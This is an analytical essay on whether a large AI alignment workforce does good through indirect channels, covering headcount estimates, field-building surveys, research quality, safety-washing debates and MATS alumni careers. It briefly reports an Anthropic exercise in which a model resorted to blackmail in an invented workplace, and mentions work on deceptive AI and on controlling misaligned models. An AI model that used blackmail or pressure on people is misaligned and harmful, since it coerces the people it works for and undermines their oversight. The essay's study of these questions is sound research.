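# The indirect value of a large AI alignment workforce

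## What the claim is and who makes up the workforce

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, even as the systems become very capable. Some researchers train models to be more honest or to follow a written specification. Others study how neural networks compute their answers (interpretability), or build tests that might catch a model pursuing an aim of its own. The alignment workforce consists of the people whom companies, governments, universities and charities pay to do this work, and its research output is the findings, methods and tools they produce.

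Some people in AI safety, the wider field that also includes policy and advocacy, think the obvious reason to pay alignment researchers, their research output, is not the main one. They argue that a large alignment workforce does much of its good in ways that don't depend on anyone using its papers: its members take jobs inside AI companies, advise governments, direct AI systems that do research, and press for caution. These benefits are the workforce's indirect value. If the argument holds, a funder could sensibly pay to train a researcher even if no one ever uses that researcher's papers.

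The worry behind the field is that a capable AI system might want something people do not. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical research group, gave a simplified example on the podcast AXRP (2021). In it, the AI wants a lot of paperclips in the long run, humanity wants to flourish, and the future is a compromise between the two. If the AI systems are much more competent than the people, the compromise may be nearly all paperclips. The interviewer asked how this could be so much worse than having a really bad employee today. Christiano thought the comparison was fairly good, but suspected that some others in the field would disagree.

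### Employers and ways in

Alignment researchers work at frontier AI companies, the ones that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also work at government bodies, above all Britain's AI Security Institute, at non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, at start-ups such as Goodfire, and in university groups. David Krueger, an academic in the field, told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. That feeling is somewhat exaggerated, since some company employees report little more access than academics have.

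Few people enter the field by a standard career path. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) groups the usual routes into books and other content, university and local groups, courses and fellowships, and conferences and retreats. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), on a team that gave more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on catastrophic risks, now mostly from AI. "Capacity-building" is the funder's term for what others call field-building.

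MATS, a programme that Stanford students started in 2021, pairs newcomers to alignment research with established researchers as mentors. Participants do a project under their mentor, and some then stay with the mentor's organisation or found their own.

By Bergal's account, Marius Hobbhahn followed several of these routes. Someone gave Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in the first week of university in 2015. Hobbhahn went on to take degrees in computer science and machine learning, received a grant in 2022 for safety research on the side, and joined MATS in early 2023. Hobbhahn left MATS convinced that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it, and started Apollo Research to test for it. Bergal acknowledges that such stories are partly cherry-picked, though the funder's career surveys also credit field-building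 programmes with a good deal of influence.

### How many people there are

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the most detailed count. It estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from McAleese's 2022 estimates of about 300 and 100.

McAleese listed every organisation that turned up in a search, then estimated each one's full-time staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. The post describes these estimates as intuitive guesses. The technical list came to 67 active organisations and 604 people. The AI Security Institute is the largest, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, so the three companies together account for about one in seven people on the list.

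That share is almost certainly too low. McAleese estimated the companies' numbers from their published research agendas and papers, counting only teams that do safety or interpretability full time. This left out staff who do some safety work alongside other work, and McAleese acknowledged that there could be many of them. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another reader, an academic, pointed out that many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and McAleese agreed that the number measures staff at such organisations. A third noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and calculated that if the pattern held, the true technical total would be 50 to 100% higher than the present figure, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

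The technical list also overcounts alignment researchers somewhat. It includes 20 people at MATS itself and 18 at Constellation, a Berkeley centre that houses safety organisations and runs fellowships. Staff like these help others do research, and many of them presumably do none. The list also covers computer security and forecasting, so the 604 people on it work in technical AI safety, which is a broader category than alignment research.

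Part of the apparent growth from 400 to 1,100 reflects a more thorough search. On the other hand, McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff by giving each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding, including 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This method inflates the early years and flattens the curve. Growth of 21% from 604 would give roughly 730 in 2026, but that is an extrapolation, not a count.

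An estimate from 2026 is much smaller because it uses a narrower definition. In *PSA*, a short post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's debate takes place, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) wrote that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They listed ARC, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. They thought everyone else was doing something less direct: measuring what models can do, assessing risks, working on policy, studying how misalignment arises, or working on "control", which is keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Nguyen and Barnett were not complaining. Neither works on alignment, and they later called the post's title unnecessarily provocative.

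One reply put the number of people doing "direct alignment work" at probably a few hundred. This count included people who study how a model's training carries over to new situations, look for ways to supervise models on tasks that people struggle to check, or probe models for bad behaviour. The reasoning was that much of what they learn from today's systems will still matter for stronger ones. Other participants in the *PSA* thread doubted this, because a method that works on a weak model may work *because* the model is weak. Someone else asked whether the goal was to find methods that hold at any level of capability, or methods good enough for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help to align their successors. The second goal is perhaps much easier, and many more people could claim to be working on it.

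Estimates of the workforce's size range from a handful of people to perhaps a thousand, depending on what counts as alignment and who makes the estimate. The narrow definitions may well be right for measuring research output, but they are probably too narrow for measuring indirect value. A person who measures models' hacking skills at a government institute is not aligning a superintelligence, but can still advise a minister or sign a public letter.

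### The claim and its sources

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who joined DeepMind in late 2020, made an early version of the claim in a comment from about that year. Shah was responding to a talk by Buck Shlegeris, now the head of Redwood Research, which treated safety research as valuable because it could solve the technical problem. Shah also cared about other sources of impact and named three. The first was field-building, because research done now trains people who can analyse the problem later, when there is more evidence about what powerful AI looks like. The second was credibility. Knowing how to align AI is no use if the people who build it ignore the answer, and a record of research establishes safety researchers as the people to consult. (By 2023 some in the field were complaining that too much work aimed only to make alignment "seem legit".) The third was influence on strategy,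 because companies become less likely to build risky systems if research makes clear which ones are risky.

Shah's list is more modest than the claim it anticipates, because all three items are effects of research. Research influences strategy only if somebody reads the findings and acts on them, so this influence is not indirect value in the strict sense. Credibility can last even if nobody applies the papers, but it would not last long if the companies' own scientists thought the papers were bad. Only field-building is nearly independent of the results, since people can learn from a project that fails.

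A stronger statement appeared in March 2026, in the comments on Bergal's post. One commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and concluded that funders should put less into recruiting beginners. Another replied that this was beside the point, because very little of the impact of people in AI safety "is downstream of their research".

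The second commenter replied that most of the impact comes from helping people understand what is going on with AI, how much is at stake and what might reduce the risk, and that this work is mostly not technical research at the moment. Another large part comes from building tools or using AI systems in ways that might help end the period of acute danger, for instance by making it easier for countries, companies or politicians to coordinate. The commenter thinks most current alignment work is useless but says the claim does not rest on this, because most work in any field is useless and it would be surprising if alignment were an exception.

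One participant, who sounds experienced, asserted this without giving any data. The comment also fits poorly with the usual case for a large workforce. Explaining AI to people is a job for writers and advisers at least as much as for researchers, so one could accept the comment and conclude that the field should train fewer researchers. Someone replying later in the same thread welcomed the prospect that most recent recruits would not end up working for AI companies, but the first benefit many supporters of a large workforce name is having concerned staff inside those companies.

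The supporters usually have four effects in mind:

- Concerned staff inside AI companies: people who take the risks seriously hold jobs where they can influence what a company builds and releases, or tell outsiders when something is wrong.
- An expert pool: governments and independent assessors can hire or consult people who understand advanced AI.
- People ready to direct automated alignment research: once AI systems do most of the work, someone still has to set the tasks and judge the results.
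- A constituency for caution: a group with a shared concern, and enough numbers or standing, can press companies and governments to go slower or more carefully.

### Four things that "quality" can mean

Arguments about whether the field should grow often depend on the quality of the people it would attract, but "quality" can refer to several things. Research quality is how true, new and useful the work is. Competence is a person's knowledge and skill, such as understanding how models are trained or quickly seeing why a test does not measure what it is meant to. Concern about risk depends on what a person believes and cares about. Credentials are the degrees, publications and past employers that let strangers judge someone without checking their work.

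The average quality of researchers and the average quality of research are different things, but they are easy to confuse. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post in favour of faster growth, responds to the fear that growth will dilute the field. It argues that the average quality of *research* need not fall, since most smart people do not yet work on AI safety, and that growth would be worth it even if the average quality of *researchers* did fall. A field could recruit very able researchers and still produce poor research if they worked on questions that lead nowhere.

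Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about a year of internships after university. Nanda called the theoretical work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute "kind of useless impact wise", and the experiments at DeepMind were not particularly impactful either. But the DeepMind internship taught Nanda real skills and made the career seem possible, and Nanda then took a job at Anthropic. Although the year produced little valuable research, the field gained a competent researcher. This is one success story, so it can't tell us how often such a year produces neither useful research nor a competent researcher.

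A person can also have concern without competence, or the reverse. An engineer doing capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, may know far more about them than most alignment researchers and not be worried at all, while a worried student may know very little. A company or ministry needs someone with both traits if that person is to object to a reckless decision and be right about the technical facts.

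In practice, though, the four are hard to separate, because most newcomers become competent by doing research, and others judge their competence by it. The commenter who doubted the value of recruiting beginners made this point in response to the claim that the impact did not come from research. People who cannot contribute to research are of little use to potential mentors and collaborators, so they get fewer chances to advance. The commenter conceded that this applies much less to policy and communications. The commenter also expected a minimum background in AI safety to matter soon for managing AI agents, since another AI agent could replace a manager who lacked it.

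## The reasoning: how numbers could help and where research quality enters

The four effects scale differently with workforce size, so a workforce of 1,000 would not have ten times the indirect value of a workforce of 100. The table illustrates these differences with a few toy calculations. Its figures rest on invented assumptions, so only the way each column changes with workforce size is meaningful.

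| People | Chance that at least one insider can stop a given mistake | The same chance if all insiders share a blind spot half the time | Best expert, in standard deviations above the mean | Supervisors who have AI systems to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 100 | over 99% | 50% | 2.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 3.2 | 50 |

### What each extra person adds

Suppose a company is about to release a model that it has not tested properly, and each concerned employee has a 5% chance of being in a position to stop this. The employee would have to know about the gap in the tests, attend the right meeting and have a manager who listens. If these chances are independent, the chance that nobody is in such a position is 0.95 to the power of the number of concerned employees. The chance that at least one person is in such a position is therefore 40% with 10 people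 (the number of concerned insiders in a scenario that Buck Shlegeris has described) and over 99% with 100. The eleventh employee adds three percentage points, but the hundred-and-first adds only about three hundredths of a point.

One objector may not be enough, though. If the company changes course only when at least three such people object, the chance of that happening is about 1% with a group of 10 and about 88% with a group of 100. This may well be more realistic, since a manager can fairly easily ignore one worried engineer.

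Both calculations are weakest in assuming that people judge independently. Colleagues read the same internal memos and hear the same reasons why a release is fine. They may own shares in the company, which probably hired them partly because they found its plans acceptable. Suppose that half the time the whole group shares the company's view of a decision and no one objects. The rest of the time, each person has a 10% chance of being able to stop it. The average chance per person is still 5%, but the chance that someone stops the decision never rises above 50%, however many people the company employs. If twenty people each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them would stop it would be 64%.

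As the pool of experts grows, the ability of its best member rises slowly. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. On a scale like IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, those are scores of about 123, 138 and 149. Each tenfold growth adds less than one standard deviation, and it adds even less if the newcomers are weaker. For example, if 900 recruits whose average is one standard deviation lower join a field of 100, the best person in the new field will on average be only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the best person in the old one.

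As a field grows, the number of highly able people in it rises much faster than the ability of the best person. About 2% of people are more than two standard deviations above the mean in ability, so a pool of 100 contains about two of them and a pool of 1,000 contains about 23. A larger field therefore helps an institute that wants to hire twenty good people a great deal, but does little for a minister who wants one good adviser. This assumes that both can tell who the best people are.

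Automated alignment research can use only a limited number of supervisors. If a company has enough computing power for 200 AI research projects at once, and one person can oversee four of them, the company can use 50 supervisors. A fifty-first would help only by replacing someone worse. If the AI systems improve until one person can oversee 20 projects, the company needs only ten supervisors. More computing power raises the number again, provided the company also opens the jobs.

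A constituency for caution has no such limit. A letter with 1,000 signatures carries more weight than the same letter with 100 if readers respect the signatories equally. If a field grows tenfold and outsiders give each member a fifth of the weight they used to, the field's influence doubles, but it halves if they give each member a twentieth.

*Richard Ngo's Shortform* gives a reason to think that technical work protects this standing. Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, sketched two ways the AI safety community might develop and credited the focus on technical alignment with steering it away from the worse one. The better one involved a lot of "nerding out" about machine learning. Ngo thought the community had not come very close to that either, because it had mostly nerded out about decision theory and the abstract theory of agents. Ngo admitted that both scenarios were caricatures.

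### Four ways research quality could matter

None of these calculations includes research, but its quality could change the numbers that go into them. The most visible way is that good research serves as a credential, which Rohin Shah's early argument about credibility relied on. A credential's value depends on how good the work looks to the person hiring, so a paper with a hidden error is as good a credential as a sound paper until someone finds the error. Credentials probably matter more for advisers and signatories than for insiders, whose colleagues see them work every day.

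Research also trains judgement. Someone who has spent months finding out why an experiment gave a strange result will probably be quicker to doubt a company's test results, but only if they did the research carefully. *Quality Matters Most When Stakes are Highest* (2026), a post by someone who works in AI safety, lists habits that the field's sense of urgency might encourage: accepting code from Anthropic's model Claude without reading it closely, ignoring confusion about a new result, or failing to flag a suspicious test because the release date is near. Someone who works this way for two years gets used to overlooking problems that an insider or a supervisor of AI research needs to catch.

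Programmes and employers choose people by their past work, so the field's research standards also affect who enters. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, 2023) explains the closure of the pair's shared office in Berkeley for people working on catastrophic risks. One of Pace's complaints was that many newcomers to the wider community were there for an interesting, well-paid job and not out of a deep wish to do what is right. Higher research standards would not necessarily keep such people out. Selecting strictly for skill might even favour people who later move to capabilities work, and it would turn away some who could have been good organisers or advisers.

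The truth of the research matters directly only when the research is the content of the advice. If an adviser tells a minister that a test for dangerous skills works, and it does not, the minister is worse off than with no adviser. In such cases, candour can make up for much of the weakness in the research. An adviser who has only a mediocre study can still usefully say, "We don't know whether this test works." One reply to *Quality Matters Most When Stakes are Highest* objected that the post's examples, which include a famous scientific fraud, were more about honesty than quality. It added that when AI is advancing very fast, time and human attention will be so scarce that rough work on several fronts will often beat excellent work on one, as long as people admit the flaws.

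Another reply gave an example of candour helping. The chemists Rowland and Molina, who proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, later found a complication that seemed to make the effect much smaller. They published it, although the CFC industry could use it against them. Many people who had thought the two were biased against CFCs came to respect them more, and later evidence again favoured their original theory. The commenter conceded that it is hard to know what would have happened if they had kept quiet.

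### Research done to "make alignment seem legit"

A researcher who values credentials more than content could choose projects that impress people, whether or not they help to align anything. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, wrote in October 2022 that a very substantial fraction of people doing alignment research were mainly trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit". The remark comes from a list of worries reproduced in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Lightcone runs the LessWrong forum and the Berkeley office, where by Habryka's estimate 500 to 600 people had spent time.

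Habryka objected that many good people can tell the stated aim is not the real one, and they feel deceived. He also objected that the habit spoils discussion inside the field, because people argue about the secondary effects of research instead of whether it points to something true and useful.

In the comments, one person guessed that 10 to 20% of the field was in the "seem legit" camp and that most others were trying to make progress. Habryka thought the "seem legit" share was closer to 70%, measured by funding and full-time people. Shah, speaking only for DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams, estimated that it was about 10% of their effort, and perhaps up to 20% during one project that collected examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal from their training.

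These numbers measure different things. Habryka seems to have included people who do capabilities work at Anthropic, reasoning that the company does much of that work to gain influence alongside its rivals. Habryka, who had helped assess grants for a fund that paid for many PhDs, also said that the most common reason for doing one was to make alignment look legitimate. The commenter who guessed 10 to 20% was probably thinking of a smaller group. Shah was estimating effort, while Habryka was asking about motives. When pressed on motives, Shah doubted that anyone could measure them but guessed that the share at DeepMind would be between 10 and 50%.

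Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Habryka remembered Shah saying that basically all the work at DeepMind was about convincing people that the problem was real. Shah thought he had probably been talking only about the one project and the people working on it, and Habryka agreed there was a decent chance of that.

Shah did not deny doing some research to persuade others, and defended the practice. Somebody has to explain to other AI researchers what alignment is and why it matters, and a concrete example can do that better than an argument. Habryka accepted that this was reasonable work for *some* of the field, but thought it became a problem when most people did it, because it is easy to slip from explaining a problem to making oneself look important. Shah also pointed out that the claim in the 2020 list of indirect benefits was much weaker than "the main thing you should work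 on is to make alignment legit".

Shah suspected that the real disagreement was about how useful DeepMind's experiments were. This seems right, and it makes all the percentages hard to trust. Someone who thinks an experiment is useless for alignment will look for another reason why people are doing it, and "to seem legit" is an obvious one.

More recently, Anthropic ran an exercise in which a model resorted to blackmail in an invented workplace. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results visceral enough to make the risk feel real (quoted in Willison, 2026). Because the motive was stated openly, much of Habryka's complaint about deception doesn't apply. But a policymaker who takes the result as a measure of how models usually behave is still mistaken, and may distrust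 the next warning after finding out.

Habryka's objection applies to research that people choose for its side effects, not to a workforce that honestly tries to solve alignment and also happens to supply advisers and insiders. A funder who pays for the advisers while letting the researchers believe they are funded for their papers would be somewhere in between, and the researchers might reasonably feel deceived too.

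### Easy problems and fig leaves

A field can also drift towards unhelpful research without anyone being insincere. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) asked readers to imagine two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to report what it knows, even when its sensors give a false picture. Alice learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that the work is making no progress, and switches to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and produces small but tangible results. Bob feels encouraged, and the funders keep paying. If this happens repeatedly, most people in the field end up working on easy problems, though Wentworth allowed that these might be the ones that matter.

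Wentworth tells this as a story about loss, but in terms of indirect value Alice is a success. She understands a central difficulty and has gone to work on governance, where that understanding could be very useful. She has no papers, though, so if the story is typical, a government that chooses its advisers by their publications will tend to hire Bob, who has the credentials.

Companies select as well. In a parable by Wentworth, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy, perhaps as a "political fig leaf" and perhaps out of honest concern mixed with wishful thinking. Sam consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose view might barely permit racing on a generous reading. Sam picks Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than anything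 Paul believes. Wentworth says the names are "for no particular reason", but readers in the field would have thought of Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. The parable comes with no evidence about any actual decision. If it is roughly right, a company's safety staff will mostly be people who can accept its official view, and adding more of them runs into the 50% ceiling.

Wentworth has also argued that a large influx of money would make the field's standards less tied to usefulness. If a government put $100 billion into alignment, people with nominally relevant projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field. They would judge one another's work, divide the grants, and come to adopt standards that protected what they were already doing. Cancer research has survived a good deal of waste because clinical trials eventually show what works, but alignment has no comparable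 test. Wentworth compared the problem to the folk tale of a farmer who ties a ribbon round the tree where a leprechaun has buried gold, leaves to get a shovel, and returns to find a ribbon on every tree. Good research would still exist, but newcomers would mostly learn from bad projects, competent researchers would have trouble finding each other, and officials who consulted a random expert would usually get bad advice.

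Critics answered that many fields are large and messy and still make progress. Machine learning is huge and receives a lot of public money, and its conferences reject about three-quarters of the papers they receive. France pays for an unusually large number of secure research posts and has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, against 15 for the United States. In reply to the general argument, Wentworth said that problems with quick, reliable feedback are the less dangerous part of alignment because people can see them coming, and that a field that works only on them will miss the ones that might kill everyone. Mathematics is also an imperfect comparison, since mathematicians can check a proof, but a correct proof about alignment may have nothing to do with real AI systems.

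People also disagreed about who sets a field's standards. In *The Median Researcher Problem*, Wentworth argued that roughly average researchers decide which ideas spread, because there are so many of them. One person replied that researchers do not have equal influence, since the head of a laboratory can discourage bad practice whatever the average member thinks. The same person added that, in practice, laboratory heads are often the ones chasing whatever funders and journals reward.

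Later reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* disagreed about its worth. One called it unhelpful on balance and said it was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. This reviewer thought Wentworth was holding alignment to an unusually high standard, since in many fields most work is bad, often predictably so, and a few people do good work anyway. The reviewer also thought it is often sensible to choose a problem partly because one can make progress on it. Another reviewer found much of the post insightful but thought people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

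A few good researchers can make a field's output useful, because one excellent paper can be useful however many poor ones surround it. Indirect value depends more on the typical researcher. An official who calls "an alignment researcher" gets an ordinary member of the field unless the official knows whom to ask, and a company's safety team consists mostly of ordinary members. Their competence and honesty probably matter more for these effects than the quality of their past papers, but a field that rewards weak work for long enough may also make its members less competent and honest.

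### Safety-washing

The worry so far has been that a large workforce might do less good than its supporters expect, but Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety researchers at frontier AI companies do harm. Ellen held that safety methods cannot keep up with such fast-growing models, that the same methods help companies make products, and that commercial pressure changes both the companies and the people in them. Ellen's remaining reason was safety-washing, which means using safety work or safety staff to look responsible without changing what the organisation does. That image helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

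In the comments, Remmelt distinguished actual safety from perceived safety. AI companies need investors, customers and regulators to let them keep operating, and these outsiders mostly judge by what they hear. If a safety team makes a company look much safer than it is, while making it only a little safer, outsiders will relax and the company will build bigger models than they would otherwise have allowed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the critics, restated the argument in roughly these terms, and Remmelt called his restatement a great summary.

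Cotton-Barratt agreed that the conclusion follows if the premise is true, but doubted the premise. Imperfect methods might keep AI systems safe for long enough to get important safety research out of them. Concerned staff could also make a company safer in ways unrelated to their research, for instance by getting colleagues to take a troubling result more seriously. And a team that monitors dangerous capabilities well might make the company look *less* safe in time for outsiders to act. Remmelt was sceptical about this last possibility, because a company can advertise such a team as proof that its models are powerful and in good hands.

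Cotton-Barratt's other point is that investors and regulators probably can't tell a first-rate safety team from a mediocre one, so making the team worse would hardly change how safe the company looks. Remmelt called this a fair argument and said he would consider it. If it is correct, the company's image benefits from having a safety team at all, and good research adds only to actual safety. The public would then be better off if companies that employ safety researchers employed good ones. But a funder who wants more people inside companies, whether or not their research is any good, would be paying for the presence that safety-washing requires.

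Derek Shiller, another commenter, defended even a "ceremonial" safety job. The person in it would know what was going on, could use that knowledge later, and could leave a paper trail of warnings or blow the whistle. Capabilities researchers might take the risks more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried. If company politics changed, it would help to have people already in place. Remmelt thought the question depended mainly on whistleblowing. If employees exposed bad practice, their presence might do more good than harm, but if they only talked to their colleagues, it was hard to see when they would ever resist. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that listed such jobs, disagreed with Remmelt's conclusion and thought that even non-safety roles at these companies could be the best step for some people.

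A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that if a concerned person turns down a safety job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the safety-washing will continue almost as effectively. The commenter also argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a company that employs persuasive, worried people will end up more worried than one that doesn't. The same reasoning led the commenter to favour taking capabilities jobs, partly because colleagues find it easy to dismiss a safety team member who talks about catastrophe and harder to dismiss an ordinary engineer who does.

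Convergence can also go the other way. A few worried people among hundreds of confident colleagues may change their own minds instead, and Remmelt warned that working long hours with people paid by the same employer harms one's judgement about safety.

The replacement argument is also stronger for one person than for a whole field. Replying to a similar question, Remmelt said that if organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, a whole community would see that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. Remmelt would prefer that less talented, "sketchy-looking people" took the jobs. A funder deciding whether to train several hundred more researchers is in a similar position. Its decision changes how many qualified people the companies can choose from, so it can't assume the jobs would go to someone else anyway.

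Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has taken the collective version further. He argued that alignment researchers help make the race possible, because companies use their work as a main excuse for it, and that policymakers would probably take notice if all of them resigned in protest. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this would do the companies much damage. Much of the ordinary work of training a model involves getting it to do what people want when that is hard to specify. Most of the people who do this work don't think much about catastrophic risk and would not quit, and a company could easily present them to policymakers as its alignment researchers. If Nanda is right, companies do not need concerned researchers to look responsible, which weakens the case against working there but also means that those researchers would have less influence by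 threatening to leave.

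## Surveys and career records: who joins and where they go

### What people say brought them in

Coefficient Giving, Asya Bergal's employer, surveyed people in and around the field in 2020 and 2023 to find out what its grants had achieved. The 329 respondents to the 2023 survey included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents were asked an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their current career. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

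Respondents most often named university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%), and the conferences of effective altruism (12%), a movement about how to do the most good with one's time and money. Eleven percent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Few named a place that trains researchers. Six of the 329 named MATS, which was still small and new, and nine named Redwood Research, seven of them for its bootcamps. Most of the common answers are groups, advisers, events and popular writing, so a person could join through them without having read an alignment paper.

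The career stories that Bergal collected separately give the same impression. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, credits students in Harvard's AI safety group who kept reminding Wu to apply for things. Adam Kaufman thinks a conversation with Buck Shlegeris at a retreat for student groups probably led to a job at Redwood.

Bergal lists several weaknesses in the survey. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. People answering a funder's questions may think first of the things it funds. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, before many of today's programmes had grown. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data.

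The team also chose people who were already in the field or close to it, so a student who spent a year in a university group and then went into banking had little chance of being in the sample. The survey therefore shows that people whose careers changed often give a group some of the credit, but not how often a group changes someone's career. It also doesn't measure whether those careers do any good. Someone whom a programme steered into a useless or harmful job would raise the 60% as much as anyone else.

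"Influence" can also mean much less than "I would not be here otherwise". The organisers of a 2022 online alignment course found that 123 graduates, or 37% of the cohort, were working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 participants when the course began. Using the career plans people had given in 2022 and their survey answers in 2024, the organisers estimated that 20 of the additional 105 would not be in the field without the course, and that it had helped the other 85 find good opportunities sooner. If this is typical, for every person programmes add to the field, they help about four others who would have joined anyway to do so sooner.

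### The multiplier argument

Bergal uses the survey to support the "multiplier effect" argument. Suppose you can spend some time either on direct work, such as research, or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. Persuading the friend is probably better, because it almost doubles what you achieve.

If you spend one year of a 40-year career persuading a friend to join the field, you each do 39 years of work, for a total of 78 instead of 40. But if the friend would have joined a year later anyway, you lose one year of your own work and gain one year of theirs, so there is no net gain. There is also no net gain if research will matter for only two more years, because the friend then has just one year left to contribute. Asked about short timelines, Bergal replied that they count against work with much younger people, such as high school students, but that others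 often do useful work within a year of getting involved.

The argument assumes that your own direct work would not have been unusually good and that you can persuade people as talented as yourself. The survey bears on the second assumption. Bergal offers intuitions for the first and admits to having no rigorous way to compare direct work with field-building. Bergal thinks many recent hires at places like Apollo, METR, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams could start a field-building organisation, or join one early, and would do more good there. Shlegeris didn't know how many of them had the ability but thought that any who did should strongly consider it.

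If a typical alignment researcher does no good, recruiting a second one does no good either. Someone who thinks most alignment papers are useless can still accept the multiplier argument, but only if the recruited friend becomes a good adviser, insider or campaigner. The survey has no data on whether that happens.

### Whether newcomers are skilled, concerned or both

Oliver Habryka has said that by the end of a MATS programme, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone from MATS replied that this was wrong, in their experience, but they would bet that the average participant now spends much more time on experiments, relative to strategy documents, than three years earlier, which they thought was good. An alumnus of the 2023 and 2025 summer programmes found Habryka's remark "somewhat true" but thought most participants were very concerned, citing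 a poll in which a significant minority had preordered Yudkowsky's new book. Nobody in the exchange had measured what participants knew about the risk.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 got offers. For experimental research, the programme scored each applicant who passed a first screen, with research skills counting for 50%, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. It cut the research part by up to 40% if the applicant's experience was far from the work on offer. No part of the score measured concern about risk, although applicants explained their motivation at the first stage and mentors ranked the finalists.

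As MATS becomes more selective, applicants' motives may get worse while their skills improve. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Its staff present this, along with better coding scores and mentor ratings, as a sign of rising quality. Habryka thought the acceptance rate would also fall if more people wanted to use MATS as a route to a prestigious, well-paid job in machine learning.

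Another person in the debate objected that someone can do excellent work against existential risk without believing in it, for example by building tools for alignment researchers. This seems right for research output, but the objection is weak if the aim is indirect value, which also depends on people's concern about the risk. Someone replied that it would be "a pretty bad situation" if participants did good research at MATS and then went to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

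Alumni think they gained a mixture of training and credentials. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections, and 21 with a mentor's reference. According to an analysis of the answers, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results should be treated as an upper bound on the programme's effect. In an earlier MATS survey, 72% rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said this of their peers. The most helpful mentors had more experience and more time to give. Newcomers therefore seem to learn from each other as well as from good researchers.

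### Where MATS alumni work

In the earlier survey, conducted in early to mid 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, what they were doing. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of those alumni. Of the respondents, 49% worked or interned on alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% (one person) worked on capabilities.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote in the 2026 comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that alumni hold eight safety roles for every capabilities role, according to the programme's long-term career data. When MATS had trained 446 people, it said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. If both figures are right, about 10% of alumni do capabilities work, which is seven times the share in the 2024 survey.

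Part of the gap comes from how few people the survey counted. MATS first published 7%, or five people, and later corrected this to one person out of 72. Two of the five had not completed a programme within the period analysed, and two more had replied in September 2024, after the cut-off for the statistics. Adding the two late replies back would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers this misleading because the total would still leave out several other alumni who replied late. Even if the 72 had been a perfectly random sample, one capabilities worker among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7.5%.

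More than half of the alumni, about 85 people, didn't reply, so those who did were not a random sample. For the true share of alumni working on capabilities to be 10%, about 15 of the 85, or roughly one in six, would have to be doing so. That is quite possible, because someone who has left for a capabilities job has less reason to fill in a form about alignment careers.

The categories also make the results harder to interpret. MATS said that alumni on safety teams at the large AI companies generally chose "alignment/control" and that some also chose "capabilities". The 29% who were doing independent research had no employer to classify, and some of them have presumably taken jobs since. Kidd's figure also includes later alumni, who joined a larger field with more openings at companies.

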